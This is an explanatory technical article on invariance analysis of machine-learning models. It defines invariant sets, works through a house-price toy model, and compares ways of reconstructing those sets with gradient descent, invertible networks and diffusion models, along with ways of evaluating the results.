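# Invariance analysis for designing and evaluating trustworthy machine-learning models

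## What is an invariant set, and what could it reveal about a model?

Invariance analysis examines a trained machine-learning model by looking for different inputs that the model treats as the same. A machine-learning model is a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of animal the photograph might show, and loses a lot of information in the process. Two photographs of one dog in different light may get the same scores, which is desirable. But if chest X-rays of a healthy patient and a sick patient get the same scores, the model cannot tell those two patients apart, however well it did on its test set. Invariance analysis is meant to show people which differences a model discards, so that they can judge whether it should.

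Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don't Know*, call the model under examination the subject model and write it φ. It may be a whole model or only the first part of one. For an input x it computes φ(x) = h, and the list of numbers h is the representation of x. The representation can come from the model's output or from a layer, one of the successive stages of calculation that make up a neural network. The invariant set is everything that shares the representation:

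{x : φ(x) = h}

In words: all inputs x for which φ gives h. Papers also call this set a fiber, a preimage or an equivalence class.

Such sets are common in machine learning because most models map many inputs to one output. In *Bundle Networks*, Courts and Kvinge (2021) give the example of the endless variety of pictures that count as "cat". Their interest began in materials science, where a scientist may want to know every combination of processing conditions that produces a given strength.

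### A worked example

Suppose a model of houses takes in three numbers: the bedrooms upstairs (x1), the bedrooms downstairs (x2) and the distance to the nearest station in kilometres (x3). Its first step adds up the bedrooms and leaves the distance alone:

φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2, x3)

The house (1, 2, 5) has the representation (3, 5). Any other input with that representation must have 5 as its third number, and its first two numbers must add up to 3. So the invariant set is every (t, 3 − t, 5), where t can be any number. It includes the houses (0, 3, 5) and (3, 0, 5), but not (2, 2, 5), whose representation is (4, 5). The set is a straight line in three-dimensional space.

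For a sufficiently regular subject model, Rousselot and colleagues give the size of the set by a formula:

dim φ⁻¹(h) = dim x − rank(Dφ)

Here φ⁻¹(h) denotes the invariant set, and Dφ is the table of derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry records how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The rank is the number of independent rows. In the house model the rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the dimension of the set is 3 − 2 = 1. The only direction that leaves the outputs unchanged is (1, −1, 0), which means adding a bedroom upstairs and removing one downstairs.

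The house model is a simple case because it is linear, and a linear map ignores the same directions (its kernel) at every input, as Bradshaw (2026) points out in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*. In a nonlinear model the ignored changes generally differ from input to input, so an analyst who has worked out what the model ignores around one photograph cannot assume the same for the next. Bradshaw also stresses that some loss is unavoidable at a typical input of any smooth model with fewer outputs than inputs, and calls this "a counting argument, not an architectural assumption". For example, a colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. A classifier that reduces it to 1,000 scores has a rank of at most 1,000, which leaves at least 149,528 dimensions of change that do not move the scores. The count does not show whether those dimensions hold anything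 except meaningless pixel noise, so an analyst has to look at members of the set to find out.

### The set depends on where one takes it

A second step in the house model could subtract the distance from the number of bedrooms to get a crude desirability score. The house (1, 2, 5) would score 3 − 5 = −2. The house (4, 1, 7), which has five bedrooms and is further out, would also score −2, although the first step represents it as (5, 7) rather than (3, 5). The invariant set for this score is therefore the whole plane x1 + x2 − x3 = −2, which has dimension 2 and is larger than the set for the first step. If a third step labels every house "desirable" or "undesirable" according to whether its score is above zero, the invariant set for a label contains half of all possible inputs.

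Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define these sets separately for a layer, for the logits (the raw class scores) and for the final label. The sets can grow but never shrink from one stage to the next, because if two inputs have the same values at one stage, they also have the same values at every later stage. Jacobsen and colleagues mention two common operations that merge inputs. Subsampling keeps only some of a layer's values, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −7 come out the same. Because information can survive deep into a network and go unused only at the last step, a claim that a model "ignores" something is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

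### Wanted and excessive invariance

*Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) describes the aim of training as a representation that captures whatever matters to the task and is invariant to all other variation in the data. For example, photographs of dogs differ in lighting, pose, background and camera, but a classifier has to ignore these differences and give all of them the same label.

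Whether an invariance is desirable depends on the task. The house model treats (3, 0, 5) and (1, 2, 5) as equivalent, which is appropriate for a buyer who cares only about the size of a house. But for a buyer who uses a wheelchair and needs a ground-floor bedroom, only the second house is suitable. The invariant set is the same, but the invariance is excessive for this buyer because the model ignores a difference that matters.

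Jacobsen and colleagues make this precise with an oracle, meaning any source of right answers, such as a human judge. A change to an input is a "nuisance" change if the oracle's answer stays the same, and a "semantic" change if the answer changes. Invariance is excessive where a semantic change stays inside the invariant set. Computation on the subject model alone therefore cannot establish that an invariance is excessive, because somebody has to supply the oracle's answers.

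A model is excessively invariant when its answer stays the same even though the right answer has changed. An adversarial example exposes the opposite failure. An attacker alters an input too slightly to change the right answer, but the model's answer changes because it is too sensitive to something irrelevant. Some researchers call both failures adversarial examples and distinguish perturbation-based from invariance-based kinds, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) does. In that paper's simplest case, a classifier gives the same answer to every input. It has no perturbation-based adversarial examples, since no alteration can change its answer, but it is as excessively invariant as a model can be. A more realistic case is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel fully black or fully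 white. Faint changes in the grey levels are then unlikely to fool it, but two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 can become identical once the greys are gone. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in practice, defences against one failure made the other worse.

A model can also score well on test data while ignoring changes that alter the correct answer. In another of the 2019 examples, the task is to say which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point in 500-dimensional space lies on. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It gets nearly 100% accuracy on test data. However, changing only those ten coordinates can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the classifier will still answer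 "inner".

### Testing a transformation that the tester has named

The older and more familiar way to look for invariance is to change the input in a chosen way and see whether the model's answer changes. *ML4ML* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2021) defines this formally by sorting the possible inputs into groups whose members are largely alike except in one respect, such as rotation. A model is invariant to rotation if it gives the same answer to any two members of the same group. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check this in full, because the groups are too large to collect and "largely alike" is a matter of opinion. Testers therefore approximate by rotating each test image to, for example, every whole degree from −15 to 15. The share of images that the model gets right in all 31 versions is its robust accuracy.

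One number turns out to hide a good deal. Liao and colleagues trained 600 small image classifiers and picked out twelve with almost the same robust accuracy under rotation, about 66.5%. When they compared the signals inside each network for every pair of angles, the twelve produced visibly different patterns. Some changed smoothly as the angle grew, while others jumped at particular angles. Three specialists judged the networks from these patterns, and by majority vote passed five of the twelve as invariant and failed seven. (Their verdicts agreed well though not perfectly, and there was no independent truth to check them against.)

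Liao's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Invariance testing for machine learning models* (2024), extends this kind of test from rotation to changes of background. Backgrounds are much harder to test. Rotation varies only by angle, but *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (Liao and Chen, 2022) describes the range of possible backgrounds as "vast and complex". Nobody can try them all, so the thesis relies on sampling and on an ordering of the test images.

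Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, present a tool that runs a model over the whole orbit of an input, the set of all versions that a family of transformations can produce. For example, they rotate a handwritten digit through a full circle and plot the model's confidence in the right answer at each angle. A perfectly invariant model produces a circular plot, and a dent means lower confidence at that angle. They trained one network on upright digits only and another on rotated digits as well. When the digits were rotated by 170 degrees, the first network mistook a 6 for a 9 and a 9 for a 6. The second still favoured the right answer, probably because people tend to write a 9 with a straighter side. The tool also covers outputs that should move with the input. If a street scene shifts five pixels to the right, the box that a detector draws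 around a pedestrian should shift by the same amount.

These tests take little effort to run, are repeatable and easy to interpret, and detect oversensitivity as well as invariance. Their weakness is that someone has to think of the transformation first. Zhao and colleagues note that each new application needs a relevant and meaningful family of transformations, and that their plots cannot explain why a model fails. In the house model, a tester might swap the upstairs and downstairs bedrooms, turning (1, 2, 5) into (2, 1, 5), see no change and record that the model is "invariant to swapping". The tester would be right but would miss the more general fact that the prediction does not depend on which floor any bedroom is on.

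To reconstruct an invariant set, the analyst fixes a representation, generates varied inputs that share it, and looks at how they differ, without having to specify the differences in advance. However, every member of the set has the same representation by definition, so an analyst who looks only at members will never find an adversarial example or a detector that behaves erratically when the scene shifts. A dozen samples are also not a systematic test. If none of them happens to be a rotated copy of the original, the analyst has learned very little about how the model handles rotation.

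### Generators, diffusion models and priors

School algebra was enough to find the invariant set of the house model, but nobody can solve the equations for an image network with millions of settings and then pick out the solutions that look like photographs. Researchers instead use a generator, a second model that produces new examples of some kind of data. Its developers train it on a large collection, perhaps a million photographs, until it can turn a fresh list of random numbers into a picture that might have come from the collection. Researchers take realistic candidates from the generator and run them through the subject model to check which have the right representation. An exact match isn't achievable when representations are continuous numbers, so Rousselot and colleagues measure how close a candidate comes by its fiber loss, the squared distance between its representation and the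 target. The candidate (1.1, 2, 5) has the representation (3.1, 5), so its fiber loss against the target (3, 5) is 0.1² = 0.01.

Many current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images, step by step, until nothing of the picture is left, and they train a network to remove the noise. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a picture emerges. Because the picture forms gradually, an analyst can nudge the unfinished image towards the target representation at each step. This is called guidance, and it does not require retraining the diffusion model.

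The generator brings with it a prior, written p(x), which is the distribution of inputs that count as realistic. Algebra alone would admit (−40, 43, 5) to the invariant set, a house with minus forty bedrooms upstairs. The prior removes such members and weights the rest:

p(x | h) ∝ p(x) if φ(x) = h, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose an estate agent's files hold 100 houses with the representation (3, 5): 60 with all three bedrooms upstairs, 25 with two upstairs, 10 with one and 5 with none. Samples from the invariant set should then show those four layouts in those proportions. Rombach and colleagues similarly restrict themselves to likely inputs to keep out unnatural images that happen to have the right representation.

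The analyst chooses the prior, which need not match the subject model's training data. For a safety-critical use, Rousselot and colleagues suggest a prior that deliberately includes many high-risk cases. The choice of cases greatly affects what the analyst can find. If the estate agent's files held only bungalows, every sample would be (0, 3, 5), and the analyst would see no sign that the model confuses upstairs with downstairs.

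### What advocates claim for it

Rousselot and colleagues make the broadest claim, that invariance analysis "can be integrated into the design and evaluation of trustworthy models". They and Rombach's group also list several more specific gains of this kind. Both groups develop the methods, and their claims differ in how much evidence each would need.

Developers could use invariant sets to find out what a model ignores before they release it. Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2020 about discovering a system's limitations and verifying models after training. Rousselot and colleagues think the approach failed to spread mainly because every new subject model needed its own generator, which could take more resources than training the subject model. They argue that with guidance, a team could check a model repeatedly while it is still changing. A case where a team found and fixed a fault this way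 would be convincing evidence.

Another claimed benefit of invariance analysis is that it can show where a system loses information. Many systems that answer questions about images consist of a vision encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a language model, which turns the representation into words. When such a system describes a rare anatomy as if it were the usual one, either part could be the cause. Rousselot and colleagues used the vision encoder of one system, Qwen-2B, as their subject model to see whether the information was already missing from the representation, in which case rewording the question could not recover it.

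The method may also help in choosing between models. Two classifiers can both label an X-ray correctly and still ignore different features of it. Rousselot and colleagues generate images that one classifier does not distinguish from the original, then test the other classifier on them. If the second classifier's output changes, at least one of the two has learned an invariance it should not have. Rombach and colleagues also compare models, and they use the same image encoder and decoder for every model and layer they examine to keep the comparison fair.

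Finally, Rousselot and colleagues apply the idea to how image generators are evaluated. The usual score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares generated images with real ones using the representations of a network called Inception. Flaws that don't affect these representations don't worsen the score, and the researchers show that a generator with such flaws can score better than it should. They found nothing that worried them in the images behind the misleading scores, however, and judged Inception a reasonable choice for FID.

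## How is an invariant set reconstructed?

All of these uses depend on producing members of an invariant set. An analyst can run an image network on any image and can usually calculate how changing a pixel would change its outputs. Since 2014, researchers have built four main methods on one or both of these abilities, and each later method fixes a weakness in an earlier one.

### Gradient descent on the image

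Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used no generator at all. They start with an image of random noise and look for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the fiber loss, divided by ‖h‖² to put layers with large and small values on the same scale. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

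They find the minimum using gradient descent. A computer calculates the gradient, which measures how the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this a few hundred times, cuts the step size to a tenth and continues until the total stops falling. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, but they adjust the network's settings instead of the pixels.

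The house model shows what happens without a regulariser. Suppose the target is (3, 5) and the random starting point is (−40, 44, 5). Its representation is (4, 5), which has one bedroom too many, so the fiber loss is 1. The gradient is the same for both floors, so a step of the right size removes half a bedroom from each and arrives at (−40.5, 43.5, 5), where the fiber loss is zero. This point is in the invariant set, but it is useless because one floor has a negative number of bedrooms, which the fiber loss does not penalise.

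Mahendran and Vedaldi tried two regularisers for images. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting the mean, which hardly affects moderate values but heavily penalises extreme ones. The other, total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2}

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column. With β = 1, the reconstructions developed small bright spikes, because the penalty depends on how much the brightness changes between two points, not how abruptly. With β = 2, the spikes disappeared but the edges looked washed out.

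Choosing λ also involves a trade-off. When they made it much smaller, the representations still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". When they raised the total-variation weight a hundredfold, the average error at the last layer rose from 5.3% to 8.5%. They chose the final settings partly by eye because they wanted pictures a person could interpret.

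The same trade-off appears in the house model. If the regulariser is the sum of the squared bedroom numbers and λ is 0.1, the best solution has about 1.43 bedrooms on each floor, whatever the starting point. They add up to 2.86 instead of 3, so the house is slightly outside the invariant set. Image networks are more complicated, and different starting noise can lead to different images. The reconstructions are still not samples from p(x | h), because how often a kind of image appears depends on the optimiser and the regulariser, not on how common such images are.

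A penalty on roughness also contains no information about what objects look like. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and sizes. The network evidently responds to such a picture much as it does to the original photograph. But an analyst wants to know which *realistic* photographs the network would treat alike, and a picture of scattered flamingo parts is weak evidence about that.

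### A generator trained for the subject model

Rombach and colleagues replaced the handwritten penalties with networks trained on real images. Because h alone does not determine an image, their method also has to supply the information that φ discarded. It represents this information as a separate list of numbers, v, drawn at random.

The first step is to train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short code, z̄ = E(x), and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. In the experiments with faces and animals, each image was 128 pixels square, or 49,152 numbers, and each code had 128 numbers. Since D can approximately recover the image from z̄, z̄ must contain both what φ keeps and what φ discards.

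A further network, t, separates the two. Given h, it converts the code into v, and it can also run backwards:

v = t(z̄ | h) and z̄ = t⁻¹(v | h)

Ordinary networks cannot run backwards, so t has a special structure made of coupling blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a · s₁(b, h) + m₁(b, h)
b′ = b · s₂(a′, h) + m₂(a′, h)

where s₁, s₂, m₁ and m₂ are small ordinary networks. To undo the block, the computer feeds a′ into s₂ and m₂, subtracts and divides to get b, and then uses b in the same way to get a. It never has to invert the small networks themselves, only to avoid dividing by zero. Rombach and colleagues stack 20 of these blocks for the faces and animals and shuffle the numbers between them, so that each number gets mixed with many others.

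For training, they want v to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 for each number, whatever h is. If training succeeds, v carries no information about h and contains only what φ discarded. The loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that t assigns to its code:

½‖t(z̄ | h)‖² + (N/2) log 2π − log |det ∇t(z̄ | h)|

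The first term is small when v is close to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. The second, where N is the length of the code, is constant and so does not affect training. (The paper omits the factor of ½.) The third measures how much t stretches or squeezes the space of codes around z̄, and penalises squeezing.

An example with a one-number code shows why the third term is necessary. The estate agent's files held 100 houses with the representation (3, 5). Suppose the code is the number of upstairs bedrooms, which averages 2.4 in those houses with a standard deviation of 0.86, and t can only subtract a number m and multiply by a positive number k. Minimizing the first term alone would push k to zero, which turns every house into v = 0 and makes t impossible to reverse. The third term, −log k, prevents this because it grows without limit as k shrinks. The sum of the two terms is smallest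 at m = 2.4 and k = 1/0.86, so v = (upstairs bedrooms − 2.4) / 0.86. To generate a house, the analyst draws v from the bell curve and reverses the calculation, so v = −1 gives 1.54 bedrooms upstairs and 1.46 downstairs.

This simple t still produces the wrong distribution. Three upstairs bedrooms is the most common layout in the files, but the samples form a symmetrical curve around 2.4 and include houses with more than three bedrooms upstairs and a negative number downstairs. The stacked coupling blocks can turn the bell curve into much more lopsided shapes.

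Real images are harder to handle because a dataset rarely contains many images with the same representation. When h is a long list of continuous numbers, usually only one image has a given h, so t has to learn what can vary at that h from images with similar representations.

Once t is trained, sampling is quick because each sample takes one pass through the networks. The analyst computes h for the image of interest, draws v, runs t backwards and decodes the result to get D(t⁻¹(v | h)). Features that stay the same across many samples are the ones h preserves, while φ discarded those that change.

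Rombach and colleagues also ran t forwards to get v from an ordinary photograph, then combined it with h from an adversarially altered copy. Because v was the same, the decoded picture showed how the attack had changed the representation. They trained another invertible network to rearrange the code so that particular groups of numbers stood for named properties, such as glasses or a smile. An analyst can use this network to calculate how much of a property's variation h accounts for, instead of judging by eye. However, training it requires pairs of images that share each property, so somebody has to name the properties in advance and label the images.

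Training with the likelihood loss does not require passing a generated image back through φ to check whether its representation is h. Rousselot and colleagues object that the analyst therefore has no control over how close the samples come to the invariant set.

Because t is invertible, v must have as many numbers as the code, but the set of codes with representation h usually has fewer dimensions. An invertible map can squeeze a 128-dimensional cloud of samples until it is very thin but cannot flatten it completely, so some samples will always miss the set by a little. Injective generators avoid this by starting from fewer random numbers. When Rousselot and colleagues tried several, most came marginally closer to the target than the full-dimensional versions.

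### A conditional diffusion model

In the method of Rombach and colleagues, the samples also cannot be better than the images the decoder can produce from its code. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) replaced the autoencoder and the invertible network with a single diffusion model that receives h as an extra input.

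The diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to an image x, given the noisy image, the noise level and h = φ(x). When the image is very noisy, h is the best available information about its original content, so the model learns to rely on h. The model fills in whatever h does not specify using what it has learned about images in general. To generate samples, the analyst keeps h fixed and starts from new noise each time.

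In Bordes and colleagues' main experiments, each representation h had 2,048 numbers. A small added layer reduces these to 512, which determine how strongly each block of the diffusion model amplifies or shifts its internal signals. They also tried feeding h in through the part of the model that receives the noise level, and saw no difference in the results.

They explain the conditional diffusion model's advantage with two overlapping sets of images, those with the representation h and those that look realistic. Gradient descent on the pixels moves a noise image into the first set, but almost never into the second. An ordinary diffusion model moves it into the second, whether or not the result has the representation h. The conditional model moves it towards the overlap, which contains the images an analyst wants to see.

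It matters that the training target is always the one image that h came from. Bordes and colleagues contrast their model with IC-GAN, an earlier generator that also takes a representation as input but was trained to produce images like any of up to 50 nearest neighbours of the original. IC-GAN is therefore good at producing varied images, but its samples come from a broad neighbourhood of h and many are not in the invariant set.

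A drawback of the conditional model is that each representation needs its own. Bordes and colleagues compared four image models at two layers each, and trained a separate diffusion model for each of the eight representations. They considered steering an existing diffusion model with gradients from the subject model, but this normally requires a subject model that can process noisy, partly generated images, and retraining the large models they were studying was not feasible.

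### Guiding an existing diffusion model

Rousselot and colleagues steer a diffusion model without retraining anything. They adapt non-linear diffusion trajectory matching (NDTM), which *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Sofian and colleagues, 2025) introduced and used to repair damaged photographs. Given a blurred photograph, for example, NDTM steers a diffusion model towards sharp pictures that would look the same once blurred. Rousselot and colleagues replace the blur with the subject model.

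Generation starts from pure noise. At each noise level t, with x_t as the unfinished image, the computer goes through the following steps:

1. It estimates the finished image. Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t:

   E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p(x_t)

Here σ_t² is the amount of noise. The pretrained diffusion model estimates the last factor, the score, which points towards more probable images.
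2. It runs the subject model on the estimated image and computes the fiber loss.
3. It computes a correction u_t, an array the same size as the image, starting from zero and usually taking four to eight gradient descent steps to reduce the loss.
4. It adds the correction, x̂_t = x_t + γ_t u_t, where γ_t is the guidance strength, then takes one ordinary denoising step to get x_{t−1}.
5. It repeats these steps with the slightly cleaner image until no noise is left.

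Tweedie's formula removes the obstacle that Bordes and colleagues met, because the subject model receives only estimates of clean images. But these estimates are averages over the possible clean images. If the only realistic images were an all-black square and an all-white square, and x_t were too noisy to favour either, the estimate would be mid-grey. If the subject model measures how far a square is from mid-grey, the black and white squares have the same representation and both belong to the invariant set, but the grey estimate has a different representation and a high fiber loss. The problem fades as the noise falls and the estimate approaches a single image.

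The method takes another shortcut by choosing each correction as if no more would follow. Planning all the corrections together would require a lot of computation, because gradients would have to be calculated through the entire generation process. Pandey and colleagues argue that later corrections, if flexible enough, can make up for poor early ones, and they rely on their experiments to justify the shortcut.

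The full loss for a correction is

L = L_terminal + κ_t L_control + τ_t L_score

where L_terminal is the fiber loss of the estimated image, and the two regularisers are

L_control = ‖u_t‖²
L_score = ‖∇ log p(x_t + γ_t u_t) − ∇ log p(x_t)‖²

L_control keeps the correction small. L_score penalises corrections that change the direction in which the diffusion model would have moved the image. Pandey and colleagues derive both from the requirement that guided generation should stay close to unguided generation. In their deblurring tests, image quality fell when they weighted the terminal loss so heavily that the regularisers became negligible.

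Rousselot and colleagues nevertheless found that κ_t = 0.0001 and τ_t = 0 worked reliably in most settings, so they usually switch the score term off. With the regularisers this weak, the images presumably stay realistic largely because of the denoising steps between corrections. The gradient used for the correction probably helps too, because it passes through the subject model and then through the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image.

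*Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026), a more recent paper on guidance in general, analyses this effect in an idealised case where all realistic images lie in a flat subspace. A gradient that passes through an ideal denoiser then loses every component that points out of the subspace. In the house model, suppose all realistic houses are bungalows, and the current estimate is (0, 2, 5) when the target is (3, 5). A new bedroom on either floor would reduce the fiber loss equally fast, but the denoiser removes the upstairs part of the gradient, so the correction adds a bedroom downstairs. For real denoisers, the paper claims only that the denoiser's sensitivity in each direction determines how much of the gradient gets through, so some unrealistic changes can survive.

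The guidance strength needs tuning. Rousselot and colleagues found that, depending on the diffusion model, strong guidance helps most in the middle of denoising, when much of the noise is gone but details are not yet fixed. Increasing it near the end can reduce the fiber loss further, which they attribute to a better match in texture.

### Why the target changes during generation

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the basic version of guidance sometimes produced images with too much colour and texture. Rousselot and colleagues trace this to a mismatch in detail between the target h and the early estimates of the image. The target comes from a finished photograph and may depend on fine structure such as a leopard's spots, while the estimate from Tweedie's formula is blurry early in generation. Gradient descent then adjusts the blurry estimate to match the features of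 a spotted coat, and the quickest way to do this is to add strong colours and patterns, which remain in the final image.

Their solution is to blur the target to the same degree. At each noise level they add the matching amount of noise to the original photograph x, which gives x′_t, and apply Tweedie's formula to it. The terminal loss becomes

L_terminal = ‖φ(E[x₀ | x_t]) − φ(E[x₀ | x′_t])‖²

Early on, this compares one blurred image with another, so the corrections affect large shapes and overall layout. As the noise declines, the blurred original becomes sharper and its representation approaches h. This order fits how guidance behaved in restoration experiments by Pandey and colleagues, where the corrections settled the global structure first and refined edges later.

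Information from x could leak into the samples through the changing target and make the subject model appear to preserve more than it does. Rousselot and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and a subject model that discards the colour. They gave 5,000 digits the same background colour. If colour had leaked, the samples would have clustered around that colour, but the samples showed the same spread of colours with the changing target as without it. The evidence for ImageNet is less direct. Rousselot and colleagues compared their samples by eye with those of Bordes and colleagues and judged that both methods recovered roughly the same amount of information.

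### Moving samples closer to the target

The fiber loss can also fill the gap in the training of conditional generators. Rousselot and colleagues have the generator produce an image x̃ from φ(x) during training, run x̃ through the subject model, and add

λ_fiber ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

to the generator's usual loss.

The usual loss is still necessary because a generator that always returned the same member of the set would have a fiber loss of zero but be useless to the analyst. Giving the fiber loss a high weight can also distort the distribution of samples, so a team has to balance the two losses.

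The amount of computation this addition requires depends on the type of generator. An invertible network produces a sample in one pass, so checking the sample's representation adds little computation. A diffusion model needs many denoising steps for every sample, and training would have to calculate gradients through all of them. Diffusion models gave the most faithful distributions in the comparison by Rousselot and colleagues, but they also take the most computation to improve in this way.

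Analysts can instead refine a sample after generation, with about 100 steps of gradient descent on its fiber loss. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce tiny changes that correct the representation but have no visible meaning, as in an adversarial example. Rousselot and colleagues therefore encode the sample with an autoencoder, adjust the code, and decode it after every step to measure the loss, which limits the search to images the decoder can produce.

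They demonstrate this on a coloured digit. In their dataset, the background colour determines the digit's colour, and the sample's combination was slightly wrong. Adjusting the code corrected the colours and kept the shape, whereas adjusting the pixels changed scattered dots. Adjusting the code is essentially Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation, but it starts close to the target and uses a trained decoder instead of the smoothness penalty.

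### Training time against sampling time

Guidance avoids the need to train a generator but takes longer to produce each image. Rousselot and colleagues estimate the times for ImageNet on a single A40, a graphics processor for data centres. Training a conditional diffusion model like that of Bordes and colleagues takes about 14,000 minutes, or nearly ten days, and each image then takes 0.3 minutes. Guidance requires no training, but each image takes 1.8 minutes because gradients are calculated 500 times, in five optimisation steps at each of 100 noise levels.

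For n images, the total times in minutes are 14,000 + 0.3n and 1.8n. They are equal when 1.5n = 14,000, which gives n ≈ 9,333.

| Images wanted | Train a conditional model, then sample | Guide a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,006 minutes (9.7 days) | 36 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14,300 minutes (9.9 days) | 1,800 minutes (30 hours) |
| 9,333 | 16,800 minutes (11.7 days) | 16,800 minutes (11.7 days) |
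| 50,000 | 29,000 minutes (20 days) | 90,000 minutes (62.5 days) |

Guidance is clearly the better choice for an analyst who wants to look at a few dozen pictures, but training a generator is better for computing statistics over tens of thousands of samples from one fixed model.

The difference is much larger when the subject model keeps changing, because the break-even point applies to each version separately. If a team wants 100 images from each of 20 versions of a model, guidance would take 3,600 minutes, or two and a half days. Training 20 conditional models and sampling from them would take 280,600 minutes, or more than six months, on the same processor. Rombach and colleagues trained their invertible network for 20 successive stages of one classifier, but on small images of digits, where training takes far less computation.

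These figures leave out the time spent on tuning, which both approaches need. They also do not cover the invertible network, which works on a compressed code and produces samples in one pass, so its break-even point could be quite different. And "no training" assumes that a suitable diffusion model already exists. For chest X-rays, Rousselot and colleagues had to train one themselves, with 18 million parameters and 120,000 training steps. They could then reuse it for every subject model they examined on X-rays, so a team would need to do this training only once for each kind of image.

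Guidance can also be made faster, at some loss of quality, by taking fewer optimisation steps per noise level. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Pandey and colleagues found that two were a good compromise for one of their deblurring tasks.

### What each method requires

The methods also differ in what the analyst must have to hand.

| Method | Access to the subject model | Data and generator | New training for each subject model |
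|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | Gradients | Neither | No |
| Invertible network | Outputs only | Images and an autoencoder | Yes |
| Conditional diffusion model | Outputs only | Images | Yes |
| Either trained generator with fiber loss | Gradients | As above | Yes |
| Guidance | Gradients | A pretrained diffusion model | No |

The column on access matters most to outsiders. Training an ordinary conditional generator requires only pairs of images and representations, which an analyst can collect by sending images to the subject model and recording the representations it returns. Guidance requires gradients through the subject model, which the owner of a commercial system may not provide. An outside auditor might therefore have to use the slower method or a gradient-free search. If the system returns only a label, the auditor can reconstruct only the much larger invariant set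 for that label.

Getting gradients may take some work even when the code is available. Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote two older, hand-designed image descriptors as neural networks so that standard software could calculate the derivatives needed to invert them.

An analyst does not need the subject model's training data, because the prior need not match it. For example, Rombach and colleagues examined FaceNet, a network for recognising human faces, with an invertible network trained on animal faces. But guidance with a changing target does require the original image, because the method adds noise to it. An analyst who has only a stored representation must use the fixed target or one of the other methods.

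The generator also has to suit the images being studied. Bordes and colleagues gave their ImageNet-trained diffusion model the representations of street maps in which flat colours mark the road, cars and buildings. It reconstructed the maps badly, which could have meant that the subject model had discarded the layout of the street. They then trained a second diffusion model on such maps without changing the subject model. The new reconstructions matched the originals almost exactly, so the representations had contained the layout and the first generator had been unable to reproduce it. They advise training or fine-tuning the generator on the kind of image the analyst wants to study.

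## How can one tell whether the reconstruction is right?

A good generator makes convincing images whether or not they have the target representation, so looking at a reconstruction is not enough to verify it. Rousselot and colleagues distinguish two properties that the samples should have. Fidelity is how close they come to the representation h, which the fiber loss measures. Consistency is how well the samples follow p(x | h), the distribution of realistic inputs within the invariant set. If q(x | h) is the distribution that a generator really produces, one measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

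KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x | h) log (p(x | h) / q(x | h))

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

A generator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the estate agent's files, the four layouts with the representation (3, 5) occur in the proportions 60, 25, 10 and 5, with bungalows the rarest. A generator that produces the four layouts equally often has a fiber loss of zero, but its KL divergence is 0.35, and it produces bungalows five times as often as it should. Another generator might get the proportions of the layouts right but place every house 6 km from the station instead of 5. Each of its samples has a fiber loss of 1 and lies outside the invariant set.

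Strictly speaking, a generator that matched p(x | h) perfectly would have perfect fidelity too, because p(x | h) is zero outside the set. But researchers can rarely measure that match, because a dataset seldom holds more than one image for a given h. Rousselot and colleagues therefore pool the samples for many targets. They compute h for one real image after another, generate samples from each h, and compare the whole pool with the dataset. The pool has the distribution

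q(x) = ∫ q(x | φ(x′)) p(x′) dx′

If every q(x | h) is right, q(x) equals p(x), but q(x) can also equal p(x) when the q(x | h) are wrong. This would happen with a generator that ignored h and picked houses at random from the files, or with one that returned a copy of every original.

The metric used to compare the pools also matters. For photographs, Rousselot and colleagues use FID, where lower is better. An unguided diffusion model scored 26.2, and guiding it with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, raised the score only to 28.3. Guiding it with Inception, the network on which FID is based, lowered the score to 3.8, but the same kind of samples got 33.5 when scored with another version of Inception. The guidance had matched the images to the features that FID compares, so an analyst should not use the subject model to judge the consistency of its own samples.

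### A benchmark with a known answer

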